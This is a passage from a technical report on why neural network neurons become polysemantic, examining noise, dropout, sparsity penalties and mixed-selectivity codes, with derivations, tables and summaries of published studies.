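When a feature is absent, its output should be zero, and the ReLU removes any noise that leaves the output negative. If $c$ is the output's noiseless value before the ReLU and $u$ is the noise added to it, the expected squared error is $E[\mathrm{ReLU}(c+u)^2]$.

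If $c$ is zero and the noise is symmetric, the ReLU removes exactly half of the squared noise, whatever the shape of the noise distribution. This is the case in a network without biases whose encodings are perpendicular, so adding a ReLU is not enough on its own. The shape matters when $c$ is negative, because of a negative bias or because another feature's encoding points the other way. The table gives the expected squared error in units of $s^2$ for noise of $\pm s$ and an encoding of length one.

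| Output without noise, $c$ | Encoding on one neuron | Spread evenly over two | Spread over very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $-0.5s$ | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| $-s$ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| $-1.5s$ | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

An offset of $-s$ blocks all the noise from a single neuron, since that noise never exceeds $s$. Noise from several neurons occasionally adds up to more than $s$, and some gets through. If $c$ is positive, the error is instead lower with many neurons. At $c = 0.5s$, it is 1.13 with one neuron and 1.04 with very many. When a feature is present and the noise is too small to push its output below zero, only the variance affects the error.

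Training pushes strongly towards negative offsets. Suppose there are 256 features, one per input, with perpendicular encodings of length one, and noise with $s = 0.1$. Without biases, each feature adds $0.01$ to the total loss on the input where it is present and $0.005$ on each of the 255 inputs where it is absent. This comes to 1.285, more than the loss of 1 from ignoring the feature.

A bias of $-t$ blocks noise but also lowers the output when the feature is present. The network can compensate with a longer encoding, $|W_i|^2 = 1 + t$. The largest possible noise at output $i$ is $s\|W_i\|_1$, which occurs when every neuron's noise pushes in the same direction. If $t$ equals this value, no noise gets through on inputs without the feature. The remaining loss comes from the one input that contains it:

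$$s^2|W_i|^2 = s^2 + s^3\|W_i\|_1 .$$

In this regime, noise of $\pm s$ therefore acts as an L1 penalty with $\lambda = s^3$. The reason is similar to the one for the baselines in Whittington and colleagues' non-negative networks, where a constant also had to cover the worst combination of values. With $s = 0.1$, a feature adds 0.0110 to the loss if one neuron encodes it and 0.0115 if the encoding is spread evenly over two.

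When an encoding is spread over hundreds of neurons, blocking the worst-case noise would require a very large bias, and that case almost never occurs. Letting a little noise through gives a lower loss. With the best bias and length, the loss is about 0.014 per feature, which is still higher than with a single neuron.

### From many neurons to one

Training starts with spread-out encodings, so the equivalence with an L1 penalty doesn't yet apply. The fourth-power formula shows how an encoding might begin to concentrate. For an encoding of length one spread over many neurons, with $\tau = t/s$, the error for an absent feature is approximately

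$$s^2\Big[G(\tau) + \frac{\kappa}{12}\,\tau\,\varphi(\tau)\sum_k w_k^4\Big].$$

Here $G(\tau)$ is the value for Gaussian noise, and $\varphi(\tau)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $\tau$. If the bias is negative and so is the excess kurtosis, a larger sum of fourth powers means a lower loss. If other forces hold the encoding's length fixed, gradient descent changes each weight at a rate proportional to

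$$w_k\Big(w_k^2 - \sum_l w_l^4\Big).$$

A weight grows if its square exceeds the sum of the fourth powers of all the weights in the same encoding, and shrinks otherwise. The dynamic is winner-take-all with a rising threshold, as with the L1 penalty. The ratio between a larger and a smaller weight also keeps growing, so without interference the feature settles on the neuron where its weight was largest at the start.

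The process begins slowly. For a random encoding over 256 neurons, the sum of fourth powers is about 0.012, compared with 1 for an encoding on one neuron. Only the largest 8 per cent or so of weights are above the threshold. If biases start at zero, the preference is also absent until the bias becomes negative. This slow start allows time for interference to remove positive overlaps, but also for other influences to change which weight is largest.

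Heavy-tailed noise, for which $\kappa$ is positive, has the opposite effect. It reverses the sign in the same equation, so the weights even out and each feature spreads over many neurons. The small blog experiment that compared L1 and L2 penalties also compared heavy-tailed noise with uniform noise, which has negative excess kurtosis. In its networks with an L1 penalty, heavy-tailed noise raised the measure of interference by about 5 per cent. The variation between random seeds was about 17 per cent, so this difference is weak evidence either way.

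### How noise preserves a chance collision

As under the L1 penalty, two features with opposite signs on one neuron don't disturb each other, so both can settle there.

If no input contains both features and each bias is just large enough to block the noise, sharing a neuron gives exactly the same loss as using separate neurons. Without biases, sharing gives a slightly lower loss, because the feature that is present pushes the absent feature's output far enough below zero to block the noise. With separate neurons, the absent feature's output would have an average squared error of $s^2/2$.

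Noise also creates a barrier to moving one of the features to an idle neuron. With $s = 0.1$, the feature's contribution to the loss is about 4 per cent higher at the halfway point, even if its bias and length adjust along the way. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.001$ would create roughly the same barrier.

If the largest starting weights decide where features settle, noise should leave about as many shared neurons as the L1 penalty does, which is the $n^2/4m$ derived above. A good test would compare noise of $\pm s$ with Gaussian noise of the same variance, which should not align features with neurons. Using otherwise identical networks would separate the effect of the noise distribution's shape from that of its variance.

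### Gaussian noise on the inputs

Gaussian noise can nevertheless produce sparse activity if the hidden neurons are nonlinear. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to each input and trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to reconstruct the clean version. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour images, either as raw pixels or as lists of 256 numbers from another trained network.

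Let $\eta_j$ be the change that noise causes in the activation of hidden neuron $j$, $D_{ij}$ the weight from that neuron to output $i$, and $r_i$ the output's error without noise. Averaged over the noise, the squared error at output $i$ is

$$r_i^2 - 2r_i\sum_j D_{ij}E[\eta_j] + \sum_j D_{ij}^2E[\eta_j^2] + \sum_{j\neq k}D_{ij}D_{ik}E[\eta_j\eta_k].$$

Bricken and colleagues interpret the three terms after $r_i^2$ as follows:

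- The term with $E[\eta_j]$ concerns the activation margin. Near its threshold, a ReLU passes upward noise but cuts off downward noise, which raises the neuron's average activation. The neuron can avoid this by being either well below the threshold or well above it.
- The term with $E[\eta_j^2]$ favours sparsity. A neuron far above its threshold passes on all the noise it receives, whereas one far below passes on almost none.
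- The term with $E[\eta_j\eta_k]$ favours specialisation. Two active neurons with similar input weights pick up the same noise, so their errors can add up. Neurons that respond to different parts of the input avoid this.

The margin term can raise or lower the loss on a particular input, because $r_i$ and the output weights can be positive or negative, whereas the sparsity term is always a penalty.

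Earlier work approximated small input noise by a penalty on how strongly the outputs change with the inputs. Bricken and colleagues found that training with that penalty alone produced neither sparse activity nor the specialised neurons they saw with noise. They therefore avoided the approximation and calculated what happens when noise pushes a neuron across its threshold.

In the networks with 10,000 hidden neurons, fewer neurons were active on each input as the noise increased. The neurons' biases converged to a common negative value, and the lengths of their input weights to another common value. Replacing all the biases with a single shared one gave almost the same performance and sparsity. At first the sparsity did not come from dead neurons, which never activate on any input. With the optimiser Adam, many neurons died if training continued long after the loss had levelled off, but this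 did not affect the loss.

In networks trained on raw pixels, many neurons came to respond to edges at a particular angle, or to a small spot that differed from its surroundings. These response patterns resemble those of neurons in the visual system, though the researchers compared them only by eye. An L1 penalty on activity, combined with a fixed length for the weights, produced edge detectors and textures but no spot detectors. The researchers also found that noise caused neurons' activations to vary together less strongly in networks trained with more noise.

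When the researchers gradually removed the noise, the single-layer networks stayed sparse and performed about as well as before. In an image-classification task, a network trained with moderate noise had 45 per cent of its neurons active, compared with 66 per cent in a network trained without noise. Accuracy was also higher with noise, at 94.3 per cent compared with 93.4 per cent.

A small GPT-2-style language model showed a similar pattern. The researchers injected noise before each of its three feedforward layers for the first 200,000 of 1.7 million training steps. At a noise level of 3, about 6, 2 and 14 per cent of neurons in the three layers were active at the end of training, compared with 17, 18 and 30 per cent without noise, and the validation loss was slightly lower. In AlexNet, an image classifier with convolutional layers, noise on the input pixels reduced validation accuracy from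 82 to about 62 per cent, and the extra sparsity came from dead neurons.

Even the single-layer networks did not always become sparse. With plain stochastic gradient descent and either a low learning rate or large batches, the network kept about half its neurons active on the simpler version of CIFAR-10. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the random effects of the noise average out under these settings. On raw pixels, however, the networks became sparse even when every training step used all 50,000 images.

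### Why the two findings are compatible

Bricken and colleagues suggest that training with noise might remove polysemanticity, whereas Lecomte and colleagues identify noise as a cause of it. The two groups add noise in different places in their networks. In the linear hidden layer, the shape of the noise distribution has to favour the neuron axes. In the denoising networks, the hidden ReLUs already make the axes special, so Gaussian noise is enough to make the networks sparser. Laplace noise, which has heavier tails and an excess kurtosis of 3, also made them sparser.

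"Sparse" also has two meanings here. For the linear layer, it means that each feature has nonzero weights on few neurons. Bricken and colleagues measured how many neurons were active on each input, not how many features each neuron represented. A neuron that responds to two rare features can be inactive on nearly every input and still be polysemantic. They say they found it difficult to quantify how specialised the weights were.

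Input noise can still discourage mixing. Suppose that two features are separate input coordinates and that a ReLU neuron has a weight of 1 on each. Its input noise has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of a neuron with only one such weight. To block noise equally well, it needs a threshold 1.41 times as high, but either feature alone still gives it an input of strength 1. This favours neurons that respond to one feature, but training may still not separate two features that start on the same neuron. The L1 penalty in Lecomte's model often fails to separate them.

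When Bricken and colleagues injected noise deeper in a three-layer network, the preceding layers developed very large weights and biases, which made the activations so large that the noise hardly disturbed them. This can't happen in the toy autoencoder because it uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. If the weights were separate, doubling the encoder weights and halving the decoder weights would preserve the signal while halving the noise at the output. Hidden noise therefore keeps its effect only if shared weights, weight decay or something else limits the activations.

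Under an L1 penalty on activity, the network can do the opposite and reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its output weights. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of the weights in their L1 comparison partly to prevent this.

### Which real noise has the right shape?

For noise to concentrate features in a linear hidden layer by the route described here, it should be roughly independent across neurons and have lighter tails than a Gaussian. Many natural sources of noise don't have such light tails. Noise from many small independent disturbances tends to be approximately Gaussian. Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose excess kurtosis is always positive. Interference from many rare features also tends to have heavy tails, because it is usually small and occasionally large.

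Bricken and colleagues point out that some noise in the brain depends on neural activity and is correlated between neurons, though processes such as neurotransmitter diffusion also add independent noise. They cite an estimate that about 15 per cent of the brain's neurons fire at any time. If a neuron fired at random 15 per cent of the time, the excess kurtosis of its on-off activity would be about 1.8. It would be negative only if the neuron fired between about 21 and 79 per cent of the time. Such noise is also usually lopsided, and this can favour the neuron axes through the third power, so kurtosis alone doesn't determine the outcome.

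Dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, comes closer. With a dropout rate of one half and the usual rescaling, each activation is either doubled or set to zero, so the noise adds or subtracts the activation's own value. But a feature carried by a single neuron disappears half the time, so dropout favours redundant codes instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also mentions this possibility.

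Rounding errors have a suitable shape without this drawback. When a computer stores activations with limited precision, the errors are spread almost evenly between plus and minus half a rounding step, which gives an excess kurtosis of $-1.2$. But with 256 levels between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is only about 0.001. The equivalent L1 penalty grows with the cube of this standard deviation, so its strength would be only a few billionths.

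## Does noise make shared neurons useful?

In the mechanism described above, noise preserves sharing that arose by chance, and the network gains little or nothing from the sharing. A stronger claim is that noise makes shared neurons useful. If neurons are unreliable, a code that spreads each feature over many of them may work better, and training or evolution would then select it.

The simplest argument that noise makes shared neurons useful relies on redundancy. If $k$ neurons each carry the same feature with a gain of 1 and add independent noise of variance $s^2$, the average of their activations equals the feature plus noise of variance $s^2/k$. Averaging sixteen neurons therefore reduces the typical error to a quarter of a single neuron's.

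However, redundancy uses up neurons. If each of $n$ features drives $k$ of the $m$ neurons in a layer, the average neuron responds to $nk/m$ features. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, each feature can have four neurons to itself. But if each feature drives sixteen neurons, the average neuron responds to four features. Noise can therefore force features to share neurons even in a layer with four times as many neurons as features.

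### Redundancy with limited activity

Two features can share neurons without interfering. Suppose one neuron carries $x_1 + x_2$ and another carries $x_1 - x_2$, each with independent noise of variance $s^2$. Half the sum of the two activations gives $x_1$ and half their difference gives $x_2$, each with noise of variance $s^2/2$. If each neuron carried only one feature, the variance would be $s^2$.

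But the shared code also uses twice as much squared activity. If it is limited to the same squared activity as separate neurons, its gains fall to 0.71 and its advantage disappears. More generally, if the encodings are perpendicular, the best linear readout of feature $i$ has noise variance $s^2/|W_i|^2$, which depends on the length of the encoding and not on how many neurons it involves.

| What stays the same | Noise variance, separate neurons | Noise variance, both features on both neurons |
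|---|---|---|
| Gain of each connection | $s^2$ | $s^2/2$ |
| Sum of squared gains per feature | $s^2$ | $s^2$ |
| Sum of absolute gains per feature | $s^2$ | $2s^2$ |

In the toy autoencoder, encodings have a length of about one, so the sum of squared gains is roughly fixed and averaging over more neurons brings no benefit. Averaging also brings no benefit when the noise comes from random spike timing and the total number of spikes is fixed. If spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, one neuron that averages ten spikes is exactly as informative as two identical neurons that average five each.

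Limits on individual neurons can restore the advantage of sharing. Suppose features and activations must all stay between $-1$ and 1. If the two features never occur together, the neurons can carry their sum and difference at full gain, with a noise variance of $s^2/2$. If both features can reach their extremes in the same input, the gains must fall to one half, and the variance rises to $2s^2$. So when each neuron's range is limited, sharing reduces the noise in rare features but increases it in frequent ones.

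### Neurons for combinations of features

Some codes do better than separate neurons even with the same total activity. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) studies codes in which neurons respond to combinations of features. Each of the $n$ features takes one of $v$ values. For example, a shape may be a square or a triangle, and its colour red or blue.

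In a code of order $O$, each neuron responds to one combination of values of $O$ features, and every such combination has a neuron. The code of order 1 has separate neurons for squares, triangles, red objects and blue objects. The code of order 2 has one neuron for red squares, another for blue squares, and so on.

Suppose a decoder has to tell a red square from a red triangle. In the order-1 code, each object activates two neurons, and both objects activate the neuron for red. In the order-2 code, each object activates a single, different neuron. The squared distance between the two activity patterns is 2 in both codes, but the order-2 code uses half as much squared activity. Scaling it up to use the same amount doubles the squared distance, so noise has to be larger to make one object look like the other.

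Johnston and colleagues define a code's energy as the sum of squared firing rates over all neurons. Each stimulus activates one neuron for every choice of $O$ features, so the energy before scaling is $\binom{n}{O}$. Changing one feature changes which neuron is active in $\binom{n-1}{O-1}$ of these groups, and each change adds 2 to the squared distance. The smallest squared distance between stimuli, per unit of energy, is therefore

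$$\frac{2\binom{n-1}{O-1}}{\binom{n}{O}} = \frac{2O}{n}.$$

For independent Gaussian noise and the best possible decoder, the probability of an error is approximately

$$N\,Q\!\left(R\sqrt{\frac{O}{2n}}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the length of the population's response divided by the standard deviation of the noise in one neuron, and $Q(y)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $y$. $N$ is the number of stimuli at the smallest distance from the correct one. It is $n(v-1)$ if $O$ is less than $n$, and $v^n-1$ if $O$ equals $n$. With three features, five values each and $R = 9$, the formula gives these results:

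| Order of the code | Neurons needed | Smallest squared distance per unit of energy | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate features) | 15 | 0.67 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 1.33 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 3 (all features combined) | 125 | 2 | 1 in 80 million |

Simulations by Johnston and colleagues agreed with the estimate when noise was low. Higher-order codes made fewer errors at every noise level except where all codes performed at chance or made no errors. The result also held when energy was measured as the total number of spikes. The advantage comes from giving each combination of features its own direction in the space of activity patterns. Duplicating neurons does not explain it, because in the study's framework one neuron that fires ten spikes does as well as two that fire about seven each.

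### When combining features stops helping

Codes of higher order need many more neurons, and living neurons use energy even when silent. Johnston and colleagues therefore also compared codes under a fixed energy budget for both activity and maintenance. Some code of order 2 or more beats separate neurons once the budget reaches $n^2v^2$ in their units, which is 225 in the example above. The comparison is biased towards separate neurons, because it puts no limit on how reliable a single neuron can become. With a smaller budget, or with features that take many finely graded values, codes of lower order can be better.

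The size of errors matters too. If every neuron responds to one full combination of values, all wrong answers are equally likely, so a decoder that misreads an angle is as likely to be wrong by 90 degrees as by 10. Codes of lower order have a lower average squared error when energy is scarce. Neurons that respond to a range of neighbouring values make errors smaller but more frequent.

Mixed codes protect only against noise that arises after encoding. If noise shifts a feature to a neighbouring value before encoding, every code represents the wrong value, and mixing makes no difference. Larger disturbances of the input can harm some highly mixed codes more than codes that use separate neurons for each feature.

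A neuron that responds only to red squares also differs from the polysemantic neuron for dog noses and metal poles in InceptionV1. The red-square neuron responds only when both features are present, like the joint latent in the sparse autoencoder of Mencattini and colleagues, whereas the InceptionV1 neuron responds to either feature alone. Rotating the whole code would leave all distances unchanged but could make nearly every neuron respond to nearly every stimulus. As noted above, Gaussian noise gives neither the original nor the rotated code an advantage.

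To see whether brains use such codes, Johnston and colleagues reanalysed recordings from one brain area in monkeys as they sorted moving patterns into two categories. On some trials, the monkeys also had to move their eyes, which had no bearing on the category. Of 61 neurons, 40 responded to category or eye movement separately and 31 to a combination of the two, with some doing both. The researchers suggest that the brain mixes these features for reliability, since the task did not require combining them. But they note that random connections between neurons can also produce mixed responses, so the recordings don't show that reliability was the cause.

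A study of neurons that track head direction in bats found that more neurons responded to combinations of horizontal and vertical direction when the animals turned quickly, and more responded to only one of the two when they turned slowly. This fits the theory better than a fixed proportion of mixed neurons would, because fast turns leave less time to average out noise.

### Mixing that makes features harder to read

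Mixing can also make estimates of features less accurate. Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 model by Orhan and Ma in which each neuron averages the responses to two stimuli, with weights that cannot be negative. Under additive noise, this averaging makes the individual stimuli harder to recover, and in numerical comparisons it reduced accuracy more than halving the neurons' gain did.

For example, suppose two neurons carry $0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2$ and $0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2$. To recover $x_1$, a linear decoder has to multiply the first activation by 1.5 and subtract half of the second. This removes $x_2$ but raises the noise variance to $2.5s^2$. If all the weights were one half, both neurons would carry the same average, and no decoder could separate the features. The sum-and-difference code avoids this problem because its negative weight makes the encodings perpendicular.

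Shi and colleagues point out that Orhan and Ma consider only unbiased and linear decoders. Orhan and Ma's result therefore doesn't cover a ReLU with a negative bias, which can suppress interference between rare features. Orhan and Ma do suggest that mixing may suit tasks that need a function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves.

The navigation experiment in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* illustrates this last point. Animals had to compare a visual cue with a remembered one to find the direction of a reward. Neither cue alone predicted the direction. Relatively few neurons that responded to particular combinations of cues were enough to represent it accurately. In simulated populations, mixed neurons encoded the direction better per cell and per spike, but encoded individual cues less well.

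In Johnston and colleagues' model, by contrast, mixing also helps with reading one feature at a time. For two features that each take two values, and $R = 4$, their formula gives an error rate of about 2.3 per cent for separate neurons and 0.5 per cent for the mixed code. The two models have different noise and activity constraints, so one can't generalise from either to all mixed neurons.

### Noisy labels and noisy images

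In image classification, monosemantic features have been more robust to some kinds of noise. In *Beyond Interpretability* (ICLR 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an image network without labels. To get more monosemantic features, they either trained another network whose outputs could not be negative or applied a sparse autoencoder to the original network. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them.

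The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The noisy labels were used only to train the classifier, and the Gaussian noise was added only to the test images.

| Features | No added noise | 90% label noise | Strong Gaussian noise on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 66.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.1 | 45.7 | 30.7 |
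| Non-negative network | 66.8 | 48.1 | 33.3 |

Without noise, the accuracies were almost equal. The non-negative network was 13.6 percentage points ahead with 90 per cent label noise and 4.4 points ahead with image noise. On CIFAR-100, another set of images, it did slightly worse with clean labels but was 9.6 points ahead with 90 per cent label noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic features separate the classes better, which makes the classifier less likely to fit the wrong labels.

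These features existed before the researchers added noise, so the comparison measures how useful the features are for a later classifier, not what kind of neurons a network develops if its own hidden activations are noisy during training.

"Monosemantic" is also relative here. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of activating images that belonged to the neuron's most common class. The average was 1.0 for the original network, 7.2 for the sparse autoencoder and 12.3 for the non-negative network. If these are percentages, as the values suggest, most images that activated a typical "monosemantic" neuron still came from classes other than its most common one. Both methods also make the activations sparser, which may account for part of the advantage.

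### Dropout and redundant codes

Dropout, the random silencing of neurons mentioned above, is the most common form of artificial neural noise, and it favours redundant codes.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a network's layers as a noisy communication channel. If each layer loses a fraction $D$ of its neurons and the code has no redundancy, the information that survives $L$ layers is about

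$$C(1-D)^L,$$

where $C$ is the capacity without dropout. With 20 per cent dropout and ten layers, about 11 per cent is left. A network with an error-correcting code could restore the missing information after each layer and keep about $C(1-D)$, or 80 per cent. The proof covers a single layer, so the result for many layers assumes that the network can carry out this restoration.

In their account, dropout damages both a monosemantic code with one neuron per feature and a dense code that uses all its capacity, but a redundant polysemantic code can recover. Redundancy alone doesn't require polysemantic neurons, though, because each feature could have several neurons of its own. If a feature has five such neurons and the dropout rate is 20 per cent, dropout removes all five only about three times in 10,000.

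Sharing can provide this protection with fewer neurons. Suppose two features are never exactly zero, so a zero activation reveals a silenced neuron. If three neurons carry $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, the decoder can still recover both features after losing any one neuron. For example, if the first neuron is silent, the decoder subtracts $x_2$ from the sum to get $x_1$. Without the mixed neuron, the same protection would require two copies of each feature, or four neurons. With $n$ features, a single neuron that carries their sum gives the same protection as $n$ extra copies. But the decoder has to detect which neuron is missing, which a fixed linear readout can't do.

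To look for redundancy in trained networks, Marshall and Kirchner measured how the variance in a layer's activity was spread across directions. In an image autoencoder, more dropout concentrated the variance in fewer directions. In the later layers, the variance dropped off in a step-like way, which they interpret as a sign of error correction. In a separate test, a deep network trained with dropout learned to preserve information about its input without the exponential loss described above. These experiments support the idea that dropout makes codes redundant, but they don't measure how many features each neuron represents.

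### Does dropout reduce the number of features?

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many features networks represented at dropout rates from 0 to 90 per cent. The networks had between 16 and 128 hidden neurons and learned three tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether a group of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones.

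They trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations and calculated the share $q_i$ of total activation that each latent contributed. From these shares they obtained the number of effective features,

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big).$$

Four latents with equal shares of the activation count as four effective features. If one latent has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, $F$ is about 2.6.

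Increasing dropout steadily reduced the number of effective features, by up to 50 per cent. The decline was sharp in narrow networks and weaker in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature took up more neurons, which left room for fewer, and that the networks dropped the less essential features. They call these findings preliminary.

There are other possible explanations. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have learned less of the task. As the example shows, $F$ can fall because activation becomes more uneven, even if the number of features stays the same. The method works well on toy autoencoders, where its estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values, but the researchers recommend using it to compare networks rather than as an absolute count of features.

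A network with fewer features can still have more features per neuron. If dropout halves the number of features but triples the number of neurons that carry each one, the average neuron responds to 1.5 times as many features as before. Dropout could therefore reduce superposition and increase polysemanticity at the same time. Testing this would require measuring both the number of features and the number of neurons that carry each one.

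### How the decoder changes the result

The toy autoencoder shows how much the effect of dropout depends on the decoder. The following calculation is original to this text, and no simulation has tested it. It uses two neurons and two features that never occur together. Each neuron is silent half the time, and its activation doubles otherwise. The encodings have length one, and there are no biases.

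With separate neurons, the output for a feature of strength 1 is either 0 or 2, so the expected squared error is 1. The other output is always correct.

Both features can instead be spread over both neurons, with encodings $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. If only the first feature is present, its output is 0, 1 or 2, with an expected squared error of 0.5. When exactly one neuron is silent, the second output is $+1$ or $-1$ instead of zero, which adds another 0.5 to the expected error. With linear outputs, the total is therefore 1, the same as for separate neurons. An output ReLU sets the $-1$ to zero, which reduces the total to 0.75.

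If the encodings are $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, -0.71)$, the absent feature's output is never positive, so the ReLU removes its error and the total is 0.5. These differences shrink if training can adjust the encodings' lengths, but the order stays the same.

Sharing neurons also reduces error when there are spare neurons. If two features have $k$ neurons each, each feature has an expected squared error of $1/k$ when present. If both use all $2k$ neurons with opposite signs, the error falls to $1/(2k)$ when only one is present, but the features cancel when both are. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, sharing has the lower error only when $p$ is below $1/(2k-1)$, or one in seven for $k = 4$.

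In this example, whether sharing neurons has any advantage under dropout depends on the decoder. With Gaussian noise and a linear decoder, it depends on the constraint on activity. Under different constraints, the same pair of shared neurons can halve the noise variance, leave it unchanged or double it. It also depends on where the noise enters. Averaging over several neurons reduces noise that arises independently in each one, but not noise that was already in the input, because all the neurons carry the same error.

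## How do these causes combine with a shortage of neurons, and can they be told apart?

Suppose two unrelated features share one neuron, with weights of $+1$ and $-1$. Since $W_i = -W_j$, the capacity formula gives each feature half a dimension. Elhage and colleagues found such pairs in networks with too few neurons, and Lecomte's group found them in networks with more than enough. The encodings are identical in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from them why the features share a neuron.

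The rest of the layer is more informative. If 256 features fill 128 neurons, two per neuron, their capacities add up to 128, the layer's maximum. If 256 features are assigned at random to 256 neurons, their capacities add up to about 192, and 64 neurons are unused.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, offer a way to see this even in a rotated layer. They study the matrix

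$$F = \sum_i W_i W_i^T,$$

which has one row and one column per hidden neuron. Its eigenvalues give the total squared encoding length along each of $m$ perpendicular directions. With encodings of length one, a feature that has a direction to itself produces an eigenvalue of 1, an opposed pair produces 2, and an unused direction produces 0. The full layer of 128 neurons therefore has 128 eigenvalues of 2. The chance arrangement has 64 eigenvalues of 2, 128 of 1 and 64 of 0. Rotating the layer changes none of them. Eigenvalues of 2 alongside zeros mean that the layer had room to keep the features apart. However, one needs the features' encodings to compute this matrix, and so far researchers know those only in toy models.

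### From unavoidable sharing to chance

In Lecomte's model, each neuron has two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight. With $n = 256$ features, 128 neurons are just enough to give every feature a place. If the number of neurons $m$ is between 128 and 256, at least $n - m$ neurons must represent two features. A random arrangement usually has more than this minimum, because some neurons represent no feature while others represent two. The expected numbers in the table come from the earlier formula for such an arrangement, $n(n-1)/2$ divided by $2m-1$.

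| Hidden neurons | Fewest shared neurons possible | Expected shared neurons | Added by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| 160 | 96 | 102 | 6 |
| 192 | 64 | 85 | 21 |
| 256 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 16,384 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 65,536 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rows below 256 neurons were calculated for this report. Lecomte and colleagues trained only wider layers, and in a narrow layer some features might never get a free place.

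With 192 neurons, the shortage forces at least 64 to be shared, and chance adds 21 more. Chance also determines which features share a neuron, so the 85 shared neurons can't be sorted into 64 unavoidable ones and 21 accidental ones. Any given pair of features could have been separated if two others had shared a neuron instead. It can therefore make sense to ask how much of a network's polysemanticity is incidental, even when the same question about a single neuron has no answer.

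Chance adds the most sharing when the number of neurons, $m$, equals the number of features, $n$. In wider layers, the model predicts some sharing by chance alone until $m$ reaches about $n^2/4$, where the expected number of cases falls to one. Below 128 neurons, two places per neuron are not enough for all the features. The network then has to leave some out or accept some errors, and the frequency and importance of each feature matter, as in the models of Elhage and colleagues.

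### Penalties and noise change the shortage itself

These regimes take the number of features and the number of neurons as given, but penalties and noise can change both.

Weight decay can remove rare features altogether. Suppose that a penalty eliminates the 64 rarest of 256 features in a layer of 192 neurons. This ends the shortage, because each remaining feature can now have its own neuron. But 48 neurons are still expected to be polysemantic, down from 85, and all of the remaining sharing is due to chance.

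Dropout, by contrast, worsens the shortage of neurons if it makes each feature use several. For example, a layer of 512 neurons is too narrow to keep 256 features apart if each needs four neurons, even though it has twice as many neurons as features. But dropout may also reduce the number of features, as Bereska and colleagues found, so it could either worsen or ease the shortage overall.

Training can also disable neurons. Bricken and colleagues saw many neurons die when they continued training with Adam. If 64 of 256 neurons die before the features settle, only 192 are usable, and at least 64 of them must represent two features. To someone who sees only the final network, the features would seem to have plenty of spare neurons.

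### What each cause predicts

The table compares neurons that features share because there are too few neurons with neurons that features share by chance. In the second case the layer has enough neurons, but a penalty or noise maintains the sharing once it has arisen.

| Test | Prediction if a shortage is the cause | Prediction if chance is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the layer | Sharing ends once every feature can have a neuron | Each doubling of the width halves the number of shared neurons |
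| Change the random seed | The less important features share in every run | Partners change, and important features share as often as others |
| Look for idle neurons | There are none | Idle neurons exist alongside shared ones |
| Measure co-occurrence | Partners rarely occur together | Partners are a random sample, except for pairs that training has separated |
| Remove the penalty or noise late in training | Sharing remains | Partners that sometimes occur together can separate |

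Widening the layer separates the causes most clearly in a toy model, where the number of features is fixed. A wider network trained on real data may learn more features, so a shortage can persist at every width. Shi and colleagues list as an open question whether the share of features in superposition vanishes as networks get wider. They cite a 2023 study by Gurnee and others of neurons that track the kind of text a language model is reading. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model depended less on the neuron removed, but we can't infer from this whether its neurons each represented fewer features.

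Training again with a different seed tests whether the same features end up together. In Lecomte's model with 256 neurons, a given pair has a 1 in 511 chance of sharing a neuron in a second run, so of the 64 pairs in one network, an average of only about 0.1 pairs should reappear in another. But a shortage among equally important features would also produce nearly random partners. With 128 neurons, where all features must share, an average of only about 0.5 pairs should reappear. A shortage is therefore still possible when partners change between runs. It is more informative if the same partners recur, because this suggests that the data or the task brings those features together.

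*Signal in the Noise* (2025) reports that interference between features transfers from one language model to another. If this holds for models trained independently, random starting weights can't be the main source of the interference. However, the sparse autoencoders used for such comparisons also vary with their random seeds. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained two autoencoders with different seeds, and 94 per cent of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other. The other 6 per cent reflect differences between the autoencoders themselves.

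Unused neurons seem to be the most direct evidence of chance sharing, but dead neurons are unused too, which makes that evidence less reliable. If every neuron represents zero, one or two features, the number of unused neurons always equals the number of shared neurons plus $m - n$. In the example with 64 dead neurons, about 85 neurons are shared and 85 are unused. Without dead neurons, there would be about 64 of each. The two numbers are equal in both cases, so comparing them doesn't reveal whether any neurons were dead. A researcher would have to know whether the unused neurons were available while the features were settling.

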